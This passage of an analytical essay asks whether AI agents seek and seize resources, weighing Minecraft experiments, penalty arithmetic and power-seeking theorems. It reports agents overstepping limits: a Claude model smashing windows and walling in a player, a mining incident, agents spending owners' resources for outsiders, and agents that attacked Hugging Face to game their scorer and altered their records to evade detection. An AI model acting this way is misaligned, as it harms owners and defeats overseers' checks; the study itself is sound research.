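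In another test, 30 agents with identical personalities shared a village for 20 minutes, with the goal of surviving together and making the village efficient. They settled into different jobs, which determined much of what they gathered. Farmers collected seeds, artists picked flowers, and guards made fences. Partners like these reduce the need for a private stockpile, since an agent that can get bread from a farmer loses little by having no wheat. Other agents can therefore reduce accumulation by supplying a resource, or increase it by competing for one.

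Taxes tested more directly how tightly agents held on to their possessions. A law required 25 agents to put 20% of their inventories in a community chest every two minutes, and they deposited about that much. After a vote cut the rate to between 5 and 10%, they deposited about 9%. Under the original law, an agent that began with 100 logs and gathered nothing would have had 33 left after five collections. This made stockpiling less worthwhile, and the agents made no evident effort to protect what they had.

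That result is weak evidence against hoarding. Most of what the agents gave up was probably easy to replace, and language models tend to follow written rules. A law against keeping the last food in a famine would be a harder test. The project came closer to one with a chef agent that had limited food and four hungry characters to feed. The chef gave most of the food to those it thought liked it best. But its task was to distribute the food, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have kept the food for itself.

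Altera's researchers concluded that their agents lacked strong drives, such as a drive to survive, but they reported this as a limitation and didn't measure it. The best agents ran on GPT-4o, the model that attacked its neighbour in most of the ordinary trials in the empty grid. We would expect this contrast if abundance hides behaviour that scarcity brings out. The contrast is only suggestive, though, because the two studies also differed in their instructions, the agents' software and what counted as a drive.

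### Adding a rival to a crafting world

None of these experiments changes the supply of a resource while keeping the agent, its goal and the recipes the same. A crafting game with a rival would allow this. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified grid world modelled on Minecraft, in which an agent gathers logs, diamonds and platinum to make a pogo stick while an adversary competes for the materials. Researchers can change the layout, the recipes and the cost of each action.

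In one of their examples, each step has a penalty of 1 and breaking a tree might have a penalty of 5. Suppose an agent has the wood for its pogo stick, expects to need more for a second task, and would have to walk 12 extra steps if the nearest tree were gone. If a rival has a 50% chance of taking the tree, the expected loss from waiting is 6, which is more than the penalty of 5, so the agent should break the tree now. With no rival and a 2% chance that the tree will disappear, the expected loss is only 0.24, and the agent should leave the tree alone.

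An agent that takes surplus wood because it might otherwise lose it should do this much more often when the rival is present, while an agent that collects wood out of habit should take about the same amount either way. To separate caution from hoarding, the experimenters could also tell the agent on some runs that no second task will follow. Extra wood would then have no use, and an agent that still took it from the rival's side of the grid would show the first half of what the conflict claim predicts.

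## What changes when resources belong to people?

In *NovelGym*, an agent competes with an adversary for trees that neither owns. If the agent reaches a tree first, the adversary loses the chance to use it, but nothing it already had. The conflict claim is about people who already hold the resources. Nobody can test it in an empty forest, because an agent that respects owners would cut the same trees there as one that ignores them.

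Adding owners to Minecraft takes some work, because property in the ordinary game exists only where players recognise or enforce it. A log built into a player's wall yields the same wood as a log in a tree, and any player can break down the wall or open an ordinary chest behind it. An agent might leave a neighbour's chest alone because it cares what happens to the neighbour or because the neighbour could punish it, though punishment is easier to calculate.

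### The owner's penalty

An agent should gather surplus wood when the expected loss from not having it, *pL*, is greater than the cost of collecting it, *c*. Suppose the wood now sits in a neighbour's chest. Let *q* stand, in this section, for the chance that the neighbour finds out and retaliates, and let *F* be the resulting penalty in seconds of the agent's time, such as the time needed to replace confiscated tools. Taking the wood is worthwhile only if

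*pL* > *c* + *qF*.

For the agent that shared a desert grove with a rival, an extra load of wood was worth 300 seconds and took 20 to collect, so it should have cut an unowned tree. Taking the wood from someone's chest adds a risk of a penalty. If the probability *q* is 0.6 and the penalty *F* is 1,000 seconds, the agent expects to lose 600 seconds to the penalty and 20 to collecting the wood, which is more than the wood is worth. It therefore leaves the chest alone, although its goal and the scarcity of wood are the same as before.

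The penalty stops deterring if any of its terms moves far enough:

| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Take the wood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One load, *q* = 0.6, *F* = 1,000 | 300 seconds | 620 seconds | No |
| The owner catches one theft in five | 300 seconds | 220 seconds | Yes |
| The penalty is only 400 seconds | 300 seconds | 260 seconds | Yes |
| The chest holds three equally useful loads | 900 seconds | 660 seconds | Yes |

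With the other numbers fixed, the penalty stops deterring theft if the chance of being caught drops below 28% or the penalty drops below about 467 seconds. The last row matters most for the conflict claim because a penalty that doesn't grow with the amount stolen deters small thefts but not large ones, so an agent that has decided to steal has a reason to empty the chest.

A penalty also doesn't deter an agent with nothing to lose, or one that will finish its task before the owner can respond. Some thefts weaken the owner's ability to punish, as when a thief takes the owner's weapons. Bostrom's strongest claims are about a system without serious rivals, for which *qF* would be close to zero. An agent inside a Minecraft world can't easily reach that position, because whoever runs the server can remove it from outside the game.

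Owners can also sell. If the neighbour would trade a load of wood for 200 seconds of work, buying would take the agent much less time than stealing, which takes an expected 620 seconds. If the chance of being caught fell to 10%, stealing would take an expected 120 seconds and the agent would steal instead. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict this switch from trade to seizure for an agent that places no value on the people it trades with.

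An agent that does care about the owner also loses something, by its own values, when it harms them. Call this loss *D*. The agent then takes the wood only if *pL* > *c* + *qF* + *D*. Unlike the expected penalty, *D* stays the same when the owner is away, so an experimenter can tell the two apart by leaving the chest unwatched on some runs. If the agent steals only on those runs, the penalty was deterring it on the others.

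### How human players protect their things

People who share Minecraft worlds have faced this problem for years and have had to write their own rules. Frey and Sumner studied these rules in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (2019). They contacted 370,000 servers, the computers that host shared worlds, several times a day for two years. They analysed 5,216 amateur-run servers that had lasted at least a month and reported their rules in full.

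Each server starts with almost no rules and one administrator, the founder, who makes all the decisions by default. Administrators add rules by installing plugins, which are small programs that change how the server works. Lockette gives players private storage to prevent stealing, and LogBlock keeps a public history of what happens to everything in the world. Other plugins ban players temporarily or permanently. In the penalty rule, a lock raises *c*, a public history raises *q*, and a ban supplies *F*.

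Among the 1,837 servers with at least two regular players, each additional rule was associated with a maximum population about 6% higher, after adjustments for factors such as the server's age. Larger servers also relied more on rules that strengthened the administrator. *Introducing Modpol* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2022) sums up Frey's research on Minecraft servers by calling autocracy the norm.

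Most of these communities failed. Only 35% of administrators recruited any regular players besides themselves, and fewer than 5% recruited more than four. Frey's article, *Bringing big data to the science of community*, gives a failure rate of 19 in 20. Larger servers with more rules tended to have more regular players, while on small servers rules made little difference. Frey and Sumner attribute this to the rules, arguing that a large community can't survive without solving its resource problems. The data are correlations, though, and an administrator with more time and enthusiasm would probably both install more rules and keep more players.

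The rules that became more common with size dealt with bad behaviour and with the server's own computing resources. Memory was much scarcer than wood. A basic server can struggle with as few as two players, and the usual advice to owners was to add a gigabyte of memory per player. The server is a better analogue of the real world than the game's forests because somebody owns and pays for the machine, its capacity is limited, and one user's activity slows everyone else down.

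Human theft and vandalism on these servers don't support the conflict claim directly, since many players wreck things for fun. The plugins are mainly useful for experiments. Researchers could run the same agent on three servers, one with locked chests, one with a public history and bans, and one with neither, and count what it takes on each.

### Gold, broken windows and a tree house

The evidence so far on how AI agents treat players' property is mostly anecdotal. The best-known example is a 2024 account by repligate, a user of the social network X, which Micael copied to a discussion forum in *AI trying to play Minecraft*. repligate and some others connected two of Anthropic's language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus, to a Minecraft server. They used Mindcraft, which lets language models play through text commands, as Tom's Guide's *Claude was given access to Minecraft and it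 built a mansion* explains.

When the players said they needed gold, Sonnet said it would maximise gold acquisition. It kept a diary of its mistakes and changed its strategy when something didn't work. The players rarely saw it, but they fell into the holes it had dug. It sometimes brought things back to a chest in their house, and each time it smashed the windows to get in and out. When they later asked it to protect people, it killed monsters within seconds, but it also tried to wall in one player with blocks, adjusting the barrier as the player ran away. repligate called this "the closest thing I've seen to Bostrom-style catastrophic AI misalignment". Opus often forgot about the game in the same world because it was chatting.

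This account fits the conflict claim poorly. The players had asked for gold, so collecting it was Sonnet's assigned goal, not a means it discovered. Breaking the windows gave it no materials, since broken glass in Minecraft normally drops nothing. repligate guessed that going through the glass took the least effort. If so, the choice may have come from a route-finding program rather than the language model, because a program looking for the quickest way through a house will favour blocks that break easily.

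Sonnet's damage still shows what a goal-directed agent does when it faces no penalty for harm. As far as repligate reports, nobody told Sonnet to use the door, so we can't tell whether it would have kept breaking windows after a complaint. That would have been much more worrying than breaking them in the first place. The contrast with Opus suggests that the model matters as well as the software, but the evidence comes from one group's informal play.

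A second story, which circulates in online debates about AI safety, comes closer to the conflict claim because the agent takes a useful resource from its owner. A player asks an agent for wood, and the agent chops down the player's tree house. Under the penalty rule, we would expect this if *q* and *D* were both zero and the tree house were the nearest source of wood. But the agent was collecting wood for the owner and may have taken no more than the owner asked for. It misunderstood the request, which is a different fault from seeking wood for itself.

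The agent may not have known the tree house was there. Many language-model agents can issue a command to collect wood without first finding or looking at any, and a program then chooses which blocks to take. Some can place or remove blocks they have no way of seeing. A person at a keyboard would notice the ladder and the bed before swinging an axe. Agents that had to rely on what the screen shows would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the story may be better evidence about the commands than about the model's regard for property.

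### Testing for respect on purpose

One participant in those debates wants to turn such stories into a proper test. In chess, playing well and doing what people want are hard to separate, because the goal is to win. Minecraft has no agreed way of winning, so an agent can be very good at getting gold and still ruin the world for everyone else. The participant proposes training an agent on goals that a program can check and that require no knowledge of what people care about, such as filling a chest with gold, killing the dragon, or gathering a hundred villagers in one place.

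The developers would also apply whichever method they trust to make AI systems respect human wishes, using no examples from Minecraft. They would then put the agent on a server with people and see whether the game was still fun. If the agent left the tree house standing, the method would have carried over to a situation it had not covered. The test would be harder if one program controlled a thousand players at once, or planned its buildings with a simulator of the game.

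Critics raised several problems besides the agents' blindness. Language models are trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, including what counts as good and bad manners there, so the situation isn't really new to them. The proposer concedes this. Familiarity with the game casts more doubt on good behavior than on bad, since an agent that behaves badly in a familiar game would probably do worse somewhere unfamiliar. The models can also recognize Minecraft as a game, in which some mischief is acceptable, and one of the models in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment attacked far less often when given a sentence saying it was in a simulation game.

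Another suggestion was to test whether agents stay inside a permitted area. The proposer objected that a designer could enforce the boundary with a few lines of code, so the result would be weak evidence of whether the agent understood what people wanted. The same objection applies to locked chests, because a theft prevented by Lockette shows only that the lock works.

To test the conflict claim, the proposal needs a way to measure *D*. The experimenters could put a player's wooden house beside the agent and unowned trees farther away, and tell the agent which blocks belong to the house, so that ignorance couldn't explain the outcome. If the agent walks an extra minute to the trees while the owner is offline and can't find out, it is behaving as though harming the owner were at least as bad as losing 60 seconds. The experimenters could then increase the distance until the agent took wood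 from the house instead. Repeating this with requests for a boat, a bed and a furnace would show whether the agent's restraint depends on its goal. Recording how much wood the agent took would test the other half of the claim, that agents take more than they need.

### Other people's computers

Outside games, AI agents already work with resources that belong to someone, such as paid accounts, private documents and computing power. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outsiders could get agents to use these resources for the outsiders' benefit. The paper calls this resource hijacking. For example, an agent might refuse to give a stranger access to a company's graphics processors but agree to train the stranger's model on them.

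Their benchmark has 300 scenarios, each with three versions of the outsider's request. Every case runs in a simulated environment that records what the agent actually does. The researchers used the agent program OpenClaw with four language models, and compared requests to hand over a resource with requests to use the same resource for the outsider's purposes. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

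| Model | Hand over the resource | Use it for the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% |

The agents usually protected the resource itself but not the owner's interest in how it was used. Only 4.8% of Gemini's failed attacks failed for safety reasons, and in most of the rest it never used the resource, so its lower figure in the last column doesn't show greater respect for owners. The rates may also be somewhat too high. When fixed rules couldn't settle a case, GPT-5.5 judged it, and the researchers had only its "safe" verdicts rechecked, which could add successful attacks but not remove any.

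These agents were following an outsider's instructions, so the results aren't evidence of a drive to acquire resources, but they are relevant to *D*. An agent that spends its owner's money for any stranger with a routine-sounding request seems either to give the owner's interests little weight or not to notice that they are at stake. Its training might do no more to stop it if it had its own reasons to use that money.

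The most successful defence took access decisions away from the agent. A small language model identified which resource a request would use, and an ordinary program then checked the requester's identity against a list of permissions. With this defence, the share of attacks on OpenClaw that succeeded fell from 84.1% to 23.6%, while the agent completed 89.3% of legitimate tasks, down from 90.4%. Minecraft administrators similarly installed locks instead of relying on players to respect each other's property.

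### A disputed case of cryptocurrency mining

An agent that took computing power from its owner to help it reach an unrelated goal would be much better evidence for the conflict claim than any amount of tree-cutting in Minecraft. The nearest candidate appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about training an agent called ROME at the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a break-in or a faulty setting, but then found from their records that the traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was running code.

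According to the paper, the agent used graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer, although its tasks neither requested nor required this. The paper calls this behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case with safety researchers' warnings about convergent instrumental goals. An online post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, went further and claimed that the model had concluded that money would help it finish its task.

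Nothing in the paper supports that last step. If the task didn't require mining, the agent may have had no use for the proceeds, and the paper doesn't explain why it mined. Readers who discussed the post also noticed that the incident appears in the part of the paper about collecting training data, so the agent could have been one of the models that produced examples for ROME rather than ROME itself.

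A later statement from Alibaba, quoted by one of those readers, weakens the case further. According to the statement, the model was doing a security audit, had to investigate unusual processor use on a server, and decided to simulate a miner to create a suspicious process. On that account, the mining was part of an exercise that the agent had misjudged, not an attempt to get money or computing power. The quoted passage doesn't explain the outside connection. The paper still reports unauthorised use of an owner's machines, but it doesn't confirm that an agent has sought computing power as a means to something else.

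### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

A larger incident in July 2026 is better documented. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

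About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for a way to trick the program that scored them. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

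This is instrumental behaviour, and it harmed an owner. It is weaker evidence of convergence, because the agents had different tasks but were all trying to get a pass from the same scorer. A hundred Minecraft agents that earn points from the same reward table would also behave similarly. The agents in this case were also seeking information and influence over their scores, rather than trying to accumulate money or computing power.

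The agents did go further than they needed to. Within hours, they had found a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not included that check. This resembles the stockpiling in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where agents collected eight of everything because they didn't know what a recipe required. In Minecraft the extra materials came from an unowned world, whereas here another company bore the consequences of the agents' uncertainty.

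The incident also shows how a penalty can fail. The agents expected disqualification if the scorer discovered how they had got their answers, so they looked for ways to alter their own records. In terms of the penalty rule, they tried to lower *q* instead of giving up the theft. The investigators found successful alterations, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. *Brief independent investigation* reports that at least one agent refused to join and paraphrases its reasoning that the activity was malicious. These counts are approximate because the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

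Agents can also harm owners because they don't believe the owners exist. Anthropic investigated a separate set of cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models and found two recurring faults. The models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise will see no owner to respect or penalty to fear, so it will treat the company's systems much as a Minecraft agent treats an empty forest. Researchers studying property therefore need to check whether the agent understood that the owner was real before drawing conclusions from what it took.

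## Do short episodes hide the incentive to accumulate?

Taking a resource, whether from a forest or from somebody's chest, benefits an agent only if it has time to use it. Most Minecraft experiments last minutes, and then the researchers reset the world, so the agent loses everything it has saved. An agent that stops at ten logs may do so only because it has no time to use an eleventh.

### From fifteen minutes to twenty-seven hours

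MineRL's diamond task ends when the agent gets a diamond, dies or reaches 18,000 steps, according to Kanervisto and colleagues. The game runs at 20 steps a second, so the limit is 15 minutes. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) treats this as enough time for an experienced player to get a diamond. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) puts the average for people who know the game at 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It tests Dreamer 4, a successor to Dreamer, in 60-minute episodes.

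Training lasts much longer than an episode, but when a new episode starts, the agent keeps only what it has learned, so it has no reason to save resources for later episodes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer trained for 100 million steps, about 58 days of play, and by the end was finding a diamond in 0.4% of its episodes.

Recent trials have run much longer. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) let groups of three language-model agents play for 30 game days, and for 60 in some further runs. A single run at Google DeepMind lasted longer, although Yuan, Yuan and colleagues believe theirs is the longest-running study in an open-ended world. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that run, in which four agents were told to defeat the game's dragon and took 27 hours and 14 minutes to do it.

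| Test | Length | Game days |
|---|---|---|
| MineRL diamond task | 15 minutes | 0.75 |
| *Project Sid*, single agents collecting items | 30 minutes | 1.5 |
| Dreamer 4, diamond task | 1 hour | 3 |
| Yi and colleagues, collecting items | 2 hours | 6 |
| Yuan and colleagues, main runs | 10 hours | 30 |
| Faldor and colleagues | 27 hours | 81 |

The last two are closer than they look. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, game time advances only while an agent is acting. The Gemini agents' world kept going while they read results and decided what to do next, and each agent had a program running only about 40% of the time, or roughly 11 hours.

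### Does an iron pickaxe pay for itself?

A player with a stone pickaxe might make an iron one to dig faster. Suppose that finding the ore, building a furnace and smelting the iron take 300 seconds. Ordinary stone takes 0.6 seconds to break with a stone pickaxe and 0.4 seconds with an iron one, so the iron pickaxe saves 0.2 seconds a block. It repays the 300 seconds after

300 ÷ 0.2 = 1,500 blocks,

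which take ten minutes to break. A MineRL episode lasts 900 seconds. An agent that somehow began with a stone pickaxe in its hand would have 600 seconds left after making the iron one, so it would break even just as the episode ended. A real agent starts with nothing and has to walk between blocks, so it would fall short.

Harder rock makes little difference. Deepslate, which surrounds most diamonds in recent versions of the game, takes 1.15 seconds to break with a stone pickaxe and 0.75 with an iron one. The saving per block is twice that for ordinary stone, so the player needs to mine only 750 blocks to make up the time spent getting the iron pickaxe. But each block takes nearly twice as long to break, so the mining still lasts more than nine minutes.

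This calculation also leaves out wear. An iron pickaxe breaks after 250 blocks, and in ordinary stone it saves only 50 seconds over its lifetime, so one pickaxe never recovers the 300 seconds spent getting it, however long the episode. Later pickaxes take less time because the player already has a furnace and may know where to find more ore. If 280 of the 300 seconds go on getting started and each pickaxe takes another 20, each one saves a net 30 seconds. The player then breaks even with the tenth pickaxe, after 2,400 blocks and 16 minutes of breaking stone. A 15-minute episode is too short for that, while a ten-hour episode leaves plenty of time. Even then, the player breaks even only if the task requires breaking that many blocks, so iron pickaxes could save time on digging a long railway tunnel but not on making a bed.

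An agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond whether it has 15 minutes or 15 hours, so its decision to make one doesn't depend on how much time the pickaxe saves per block. Short episodes therefore still show agents gathering prerequisites. They hide gathering that would only make later work faster or safer, which is the kind that could grow into a stockpile.

### How a discount factor shortens the horizon

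An agent can have a short horizon even in a long episode. Reinforcement learners usually weigh future rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its full value. Five minutes of Minecraft is 6,000 steps. A reward five minutes away therefore counts for about a four-hundredth of its full value if γ is 0.999, but more than half if γ is 0.9999. An agent with the lower factor would hardly ever spend five minutes on a better tool, even with the whole day left.

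The discount factor also appears in some of the best-known theorems about power-seeking, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, the world is a finite set of states, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest discounted total. They define the power of a state *s* by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

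POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the highest discounted total the agent can earn starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one neighbouring state has a power of 2/3.

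A small example in the same framework shows what γ does. An agent at a fork can walk to a hilltop and stay there for good, or it can gather wood and then make a boat, a bed or a door, which it keeps for good. The hilltop, the wood and the three products each have a random reward between 0 and 1. Gathering wood is the better choice if

*h* < (1 − γ)*w* + γ*M*,

where *h* is the reward for the hilltop, *w* the reward for the wood and *M* the highest of the three rewards for products. Since *h* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that it falls below the right-hand side is just the average of the right-hand side. On average *w* is 1/2 and *M* is 3/4, so the probability is

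(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

An agent with γ = 0, which looks only one step ahead, is as likely to prefer the hilltop as the wood. The probability that an agent should gather wood rises to 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1. So a short horizon can hide the incentive to gather, although in this example about a quarter of agents should still choose the hilltop even when γ is close to 1.

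### What the theorems prove about trained agents

Turner and colleagues prove more general results of this kind. They shuffle a reward function's numbers among the states, and say that optimal agents tend to take an action if it is best under at least as many arrangements as the alternative. For every value of γ, optimal agents tend to take the action that keeps more options open, provided that the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, including its timing. Turner and colleagues describe this condition as hard to satisfy. The fork fails it, because the agent can settle on the hilltop one step sooner than it can settle with a boat.

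Turner and colleagues' theorems need much less symmetry when the discount factor γ is exactly 1 and only the long-run average reward matters. Optimal agents then tend to end up wherever they can choose among more long-run outcomes. In Pac-Man, avoiding the ghosts is optimal for most reward functions, because a dead Pac-Man has only one outcome left. This result applies to where agents end up but not how they get there, and Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

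Every Minecraft task either ends or discounts future rewards. For discount factors (γ) close to 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This conjecture, which extrapolates from their theorems, is close to the conflict claim.

The proofs also cover only optimal policies in fully observed worlds, while a Minecraft agent sees part of its world and makes mistakes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers instead whether a decision-maker is retargetable, meaning that changes to its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose a Pac-Man game can end with the player dying, eating a cherry or eating an apple. If some setting makes the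 player choose death, swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes the player choose that fruit. At least two settings therefore lead to survival for every one that leads to death.

This argument doesn't depend on the agent having foresight. A player that picks one of the three endings at random survives two times in three, and it meets the definition of retargetable. An agent that always does the same thing doesn't meet it, so the theorem wouldn't apply to a Minecraft agent that chopped trees whatever it was asked to do. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, but they label the step from there to real agents taking power from people as speculation. They also acknowledge that an agent trained on a reward may not end up pursuing that reward.

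Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about behaviour by counting arrangements of rewards. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can only count sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem for every γ implies that optimal agents tend to go there. Replying that a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much alike means giving up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive. The same problem arises in Minecraft, where a player can arrange a hundred logs in a chest in thousands of ways but has no more reason to fill it because of that.

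### A chess engine that looks further ahead

The modified chess engine that won the bounty for a surprising example tested the effect of horizon more directly, because its programmer could change how far it looked ahead without changing its goal. The engine, Stockfish, normally scores a position by features such as well-placed bishops and open lines of attack. The programmer instead rewarded it for every step its king took up the board, hoping to generate games that made a notoriously bad king opening look good. The engine moved its king forward at once at low search depths, but at high depths it mostly attacked the other player to make the advance safe and moved the king only late in the game.

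The result is weaker because the programmer left the value of checkmate at plus infinity, which gave the engine a second goal that outweighed advancing its king. A deeper search finds more checkmates, and some of the attacks may have been aimed at those. A reader of the account suggested removing that value. An engine scored only on its king's progress would still benefit from avoiding being checkmated, but it would also benefit from delaying its opponent's checkmate until its own king had reached the last row, because checkmate ends the game. If the engine attacked but delayed checkmate in this way, its attacks would clearly be a means of advancing the king.

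The programmer was also recalling work from eight years earlier and admitted to being hazy about the details, although the code is public. Also, chess always has an opponent who will punish an exposed king, and a deeper search reveals that danger, whereas an agent in an empty Minecraft forest would find no rival however far ahead it looked.

### Time to be satisfied, to trade and to be caught

In the rule for surplus wood, *pL* > *c*, a longer horizon usually raises *L*, the loss from not having the wood later, because it leaves time for more tasks that might need it. But it doesn't raise *L* for a builder who will stop after one house, just as it doesn't make an iron pickaxe worth crafting for a player who needs only 50 blocks of stone.

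A longer horizon also makes trade worth protecting. Suppose robbing a neighbour would save an agent 500 seconds once but permanently end trade that saves it 60 seconds every game day. Trade saves more time overall only if the world lasts at least nine game days. A MineRL episode is shorter than one game day, so robbery would look better there than it would be in a lasting community.

A longer episode also gives an owner more time to discover and punish a theft. If the owner has a 10% chance each day of discovering it, the chance of discovery is 10% after one day, 34% after four and 96% after thirty. In the earlier example of the neighbour's chest, theft was no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught passed 28%. On those numbers, an agent that expects to stay for four days or more should leave the chest alone.

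These restraints last only as long as the neighbour has something to offer or can retaliate. With more time, an agent can also gather enough resources to manage without the neighbour. A longer horizon therefore supports the conflict claim if the agent's advantage over its neighbours grows with time, and counts against it if the two sides stay roughly equal.

### What agents kept in the long runs

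The long Minecraft runs give some evidence about which of these effects appears, although neither study set out to measure surplus gathering. Yuan and colleagues tracked deaths, experience points and technological milestones. With their default model, 24 of 30 agents made diamond tools, on average on day 14, and six obtained obsidian, on about day 23. A 15-minute test would have ended before either milestone. The agents also kept their inventories when they died, which removed one of the main risks of holding a stockpile.

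The Gemini agents had no such protection, and they died 605 times. Five and a half hours into the run, they had stored 15 ender pearls in a shared chest. Each pearl makes one Eye of Ender, and opening the portal to the dragon took 12 eyes. One agent threw two more to locate the portal, so the stock was close to what the goal required. An agent later drowned while carrying all 12 eyes, and a teammate collected them with two and a half minutes to spare. Given these risks, a larger reserve would have been sensible, but Faldor and colleagues don't report one.

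The team did build up a large stock of code. It kept 42 helper functions available between programs, including one that fixed a fault in the crafting commands. An agent reported that fault 19 minutes into the run, after a MineRL episode would have ended, and the fix appears in 655 of the team's 2,783 programs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares count techniques as resources, so building up this code is accumulation, and the code was useful because the run was long. But the agents' general instructions asked them to build reusable tools and record what they learned, so they may not have done so unprompted. This was also a single run, on the game's Easy setting.

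### How long agents work outside games

The non-profit METR measures AI systems by the length of task they complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 15-minute episode is longer than the tasks GPT-4 could usually complete, but far shorter than the tasks recent systems can complete.

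A task's length can differ from how long accumulated resources stay useful. An agent that finishes a two-day programming job and hands over the result has no more use for spare computing time than a Minecraft agent has for wood when the episode ends. The programming agent would have a use for that time if it kept an account, a budget or its own files from one job to the next.

Knowledge carried over from earlier episodes can help agents a good deal even when no possessions carry over. Yuan and colleagues gave nine new agents the skills and shared notes that an earlier group, running on a different model, had built up over 30 game days. Seven of the nine found diamonds, compared with three of nine agents that started without that knowledge. The researchers passed the knowledge on, and in the same way, the people who deploy an office agent largely decide its horizon when they choose what it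 may keep after each job.

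## How far Minecraft results should move credence

Recipes, rivals, owners and time limits all affect how probable a given piece of agent behaviour is, so we can weigh Minecraft evidence by working with probabilities. A person's credence is their degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. How far an observation should move it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false:

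odds after = odds before × P(observation if true) ÷ P(observation if false).

Odds are another way of writing a credence. Even odds are a credence of 0.50, and odds of 3 to 1 are a credence of 0.75. A likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

The probabilities used here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them and theory doesn't supply them. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) defends a version of convergence in which agents have a reason to weaken human control over their goals, but concedes to Gallow that an argument that gives the direction of a tendency without its size establishes an incentive but not a prediction.

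### Wood for a diamond

Suppose we start with a credence of 0.50 in the pursuit claim, that trained agents will seek resources under most of the goals they are given. An agent then collects wood on its way to getting a diamond. Collecting wood might have a probability of 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.98 if it is false, because nearly every route to a diamond requires wood. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so our credence rises to 0.503.

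The second figure is so high partly because designers often tell agents which steps to take. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), the prompt for an agent that has to make an iron pickaxe begins with chopping trees and lists every later step and recipe. The planner in *StructAgent* (2026) retrieves a ready-made plan by looking up the target item in a graph of 613 items, built mainly from the game's recipe files. Such agents would collect wood whether or not trained agents have any general tendency to seek resources.

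### Wood for no stated purpose

Surplus gathering separates the two hypotheses better. Suppose an agent gathers a surplus with probability 0.5 if the pursuit claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Observing a surplus then gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raises credence from 0.50 to 0.71. Observing no surplus gives a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, and lowers credence from 0.50 to 0.38.

The 0.2 accounts for surpluses that don't come from resource seeking. Agents can gather out of habit or make things by mistake. *How²* (2025) describes "eager crafting", in which an agent makes an item it doesn't need and so uses up the materials for the one it wants. One agent trying to make a brown banner made a brown carpet instead, because the carpet's pattern appears in the grid before the banner's is complete. A researcher who counted only the items in that agent's inventory might mistake the carpet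 for evidence of stockpiling.

The 0.5 is for an experiment in which a surplus would be somewhat useful, because there are later tasks and the supply might run out. In a fifteen-minute run through a thick forest, both probabilities would be close to 0.2, so a surplus or the lack of one would be weak evidence.

### The transfer weight

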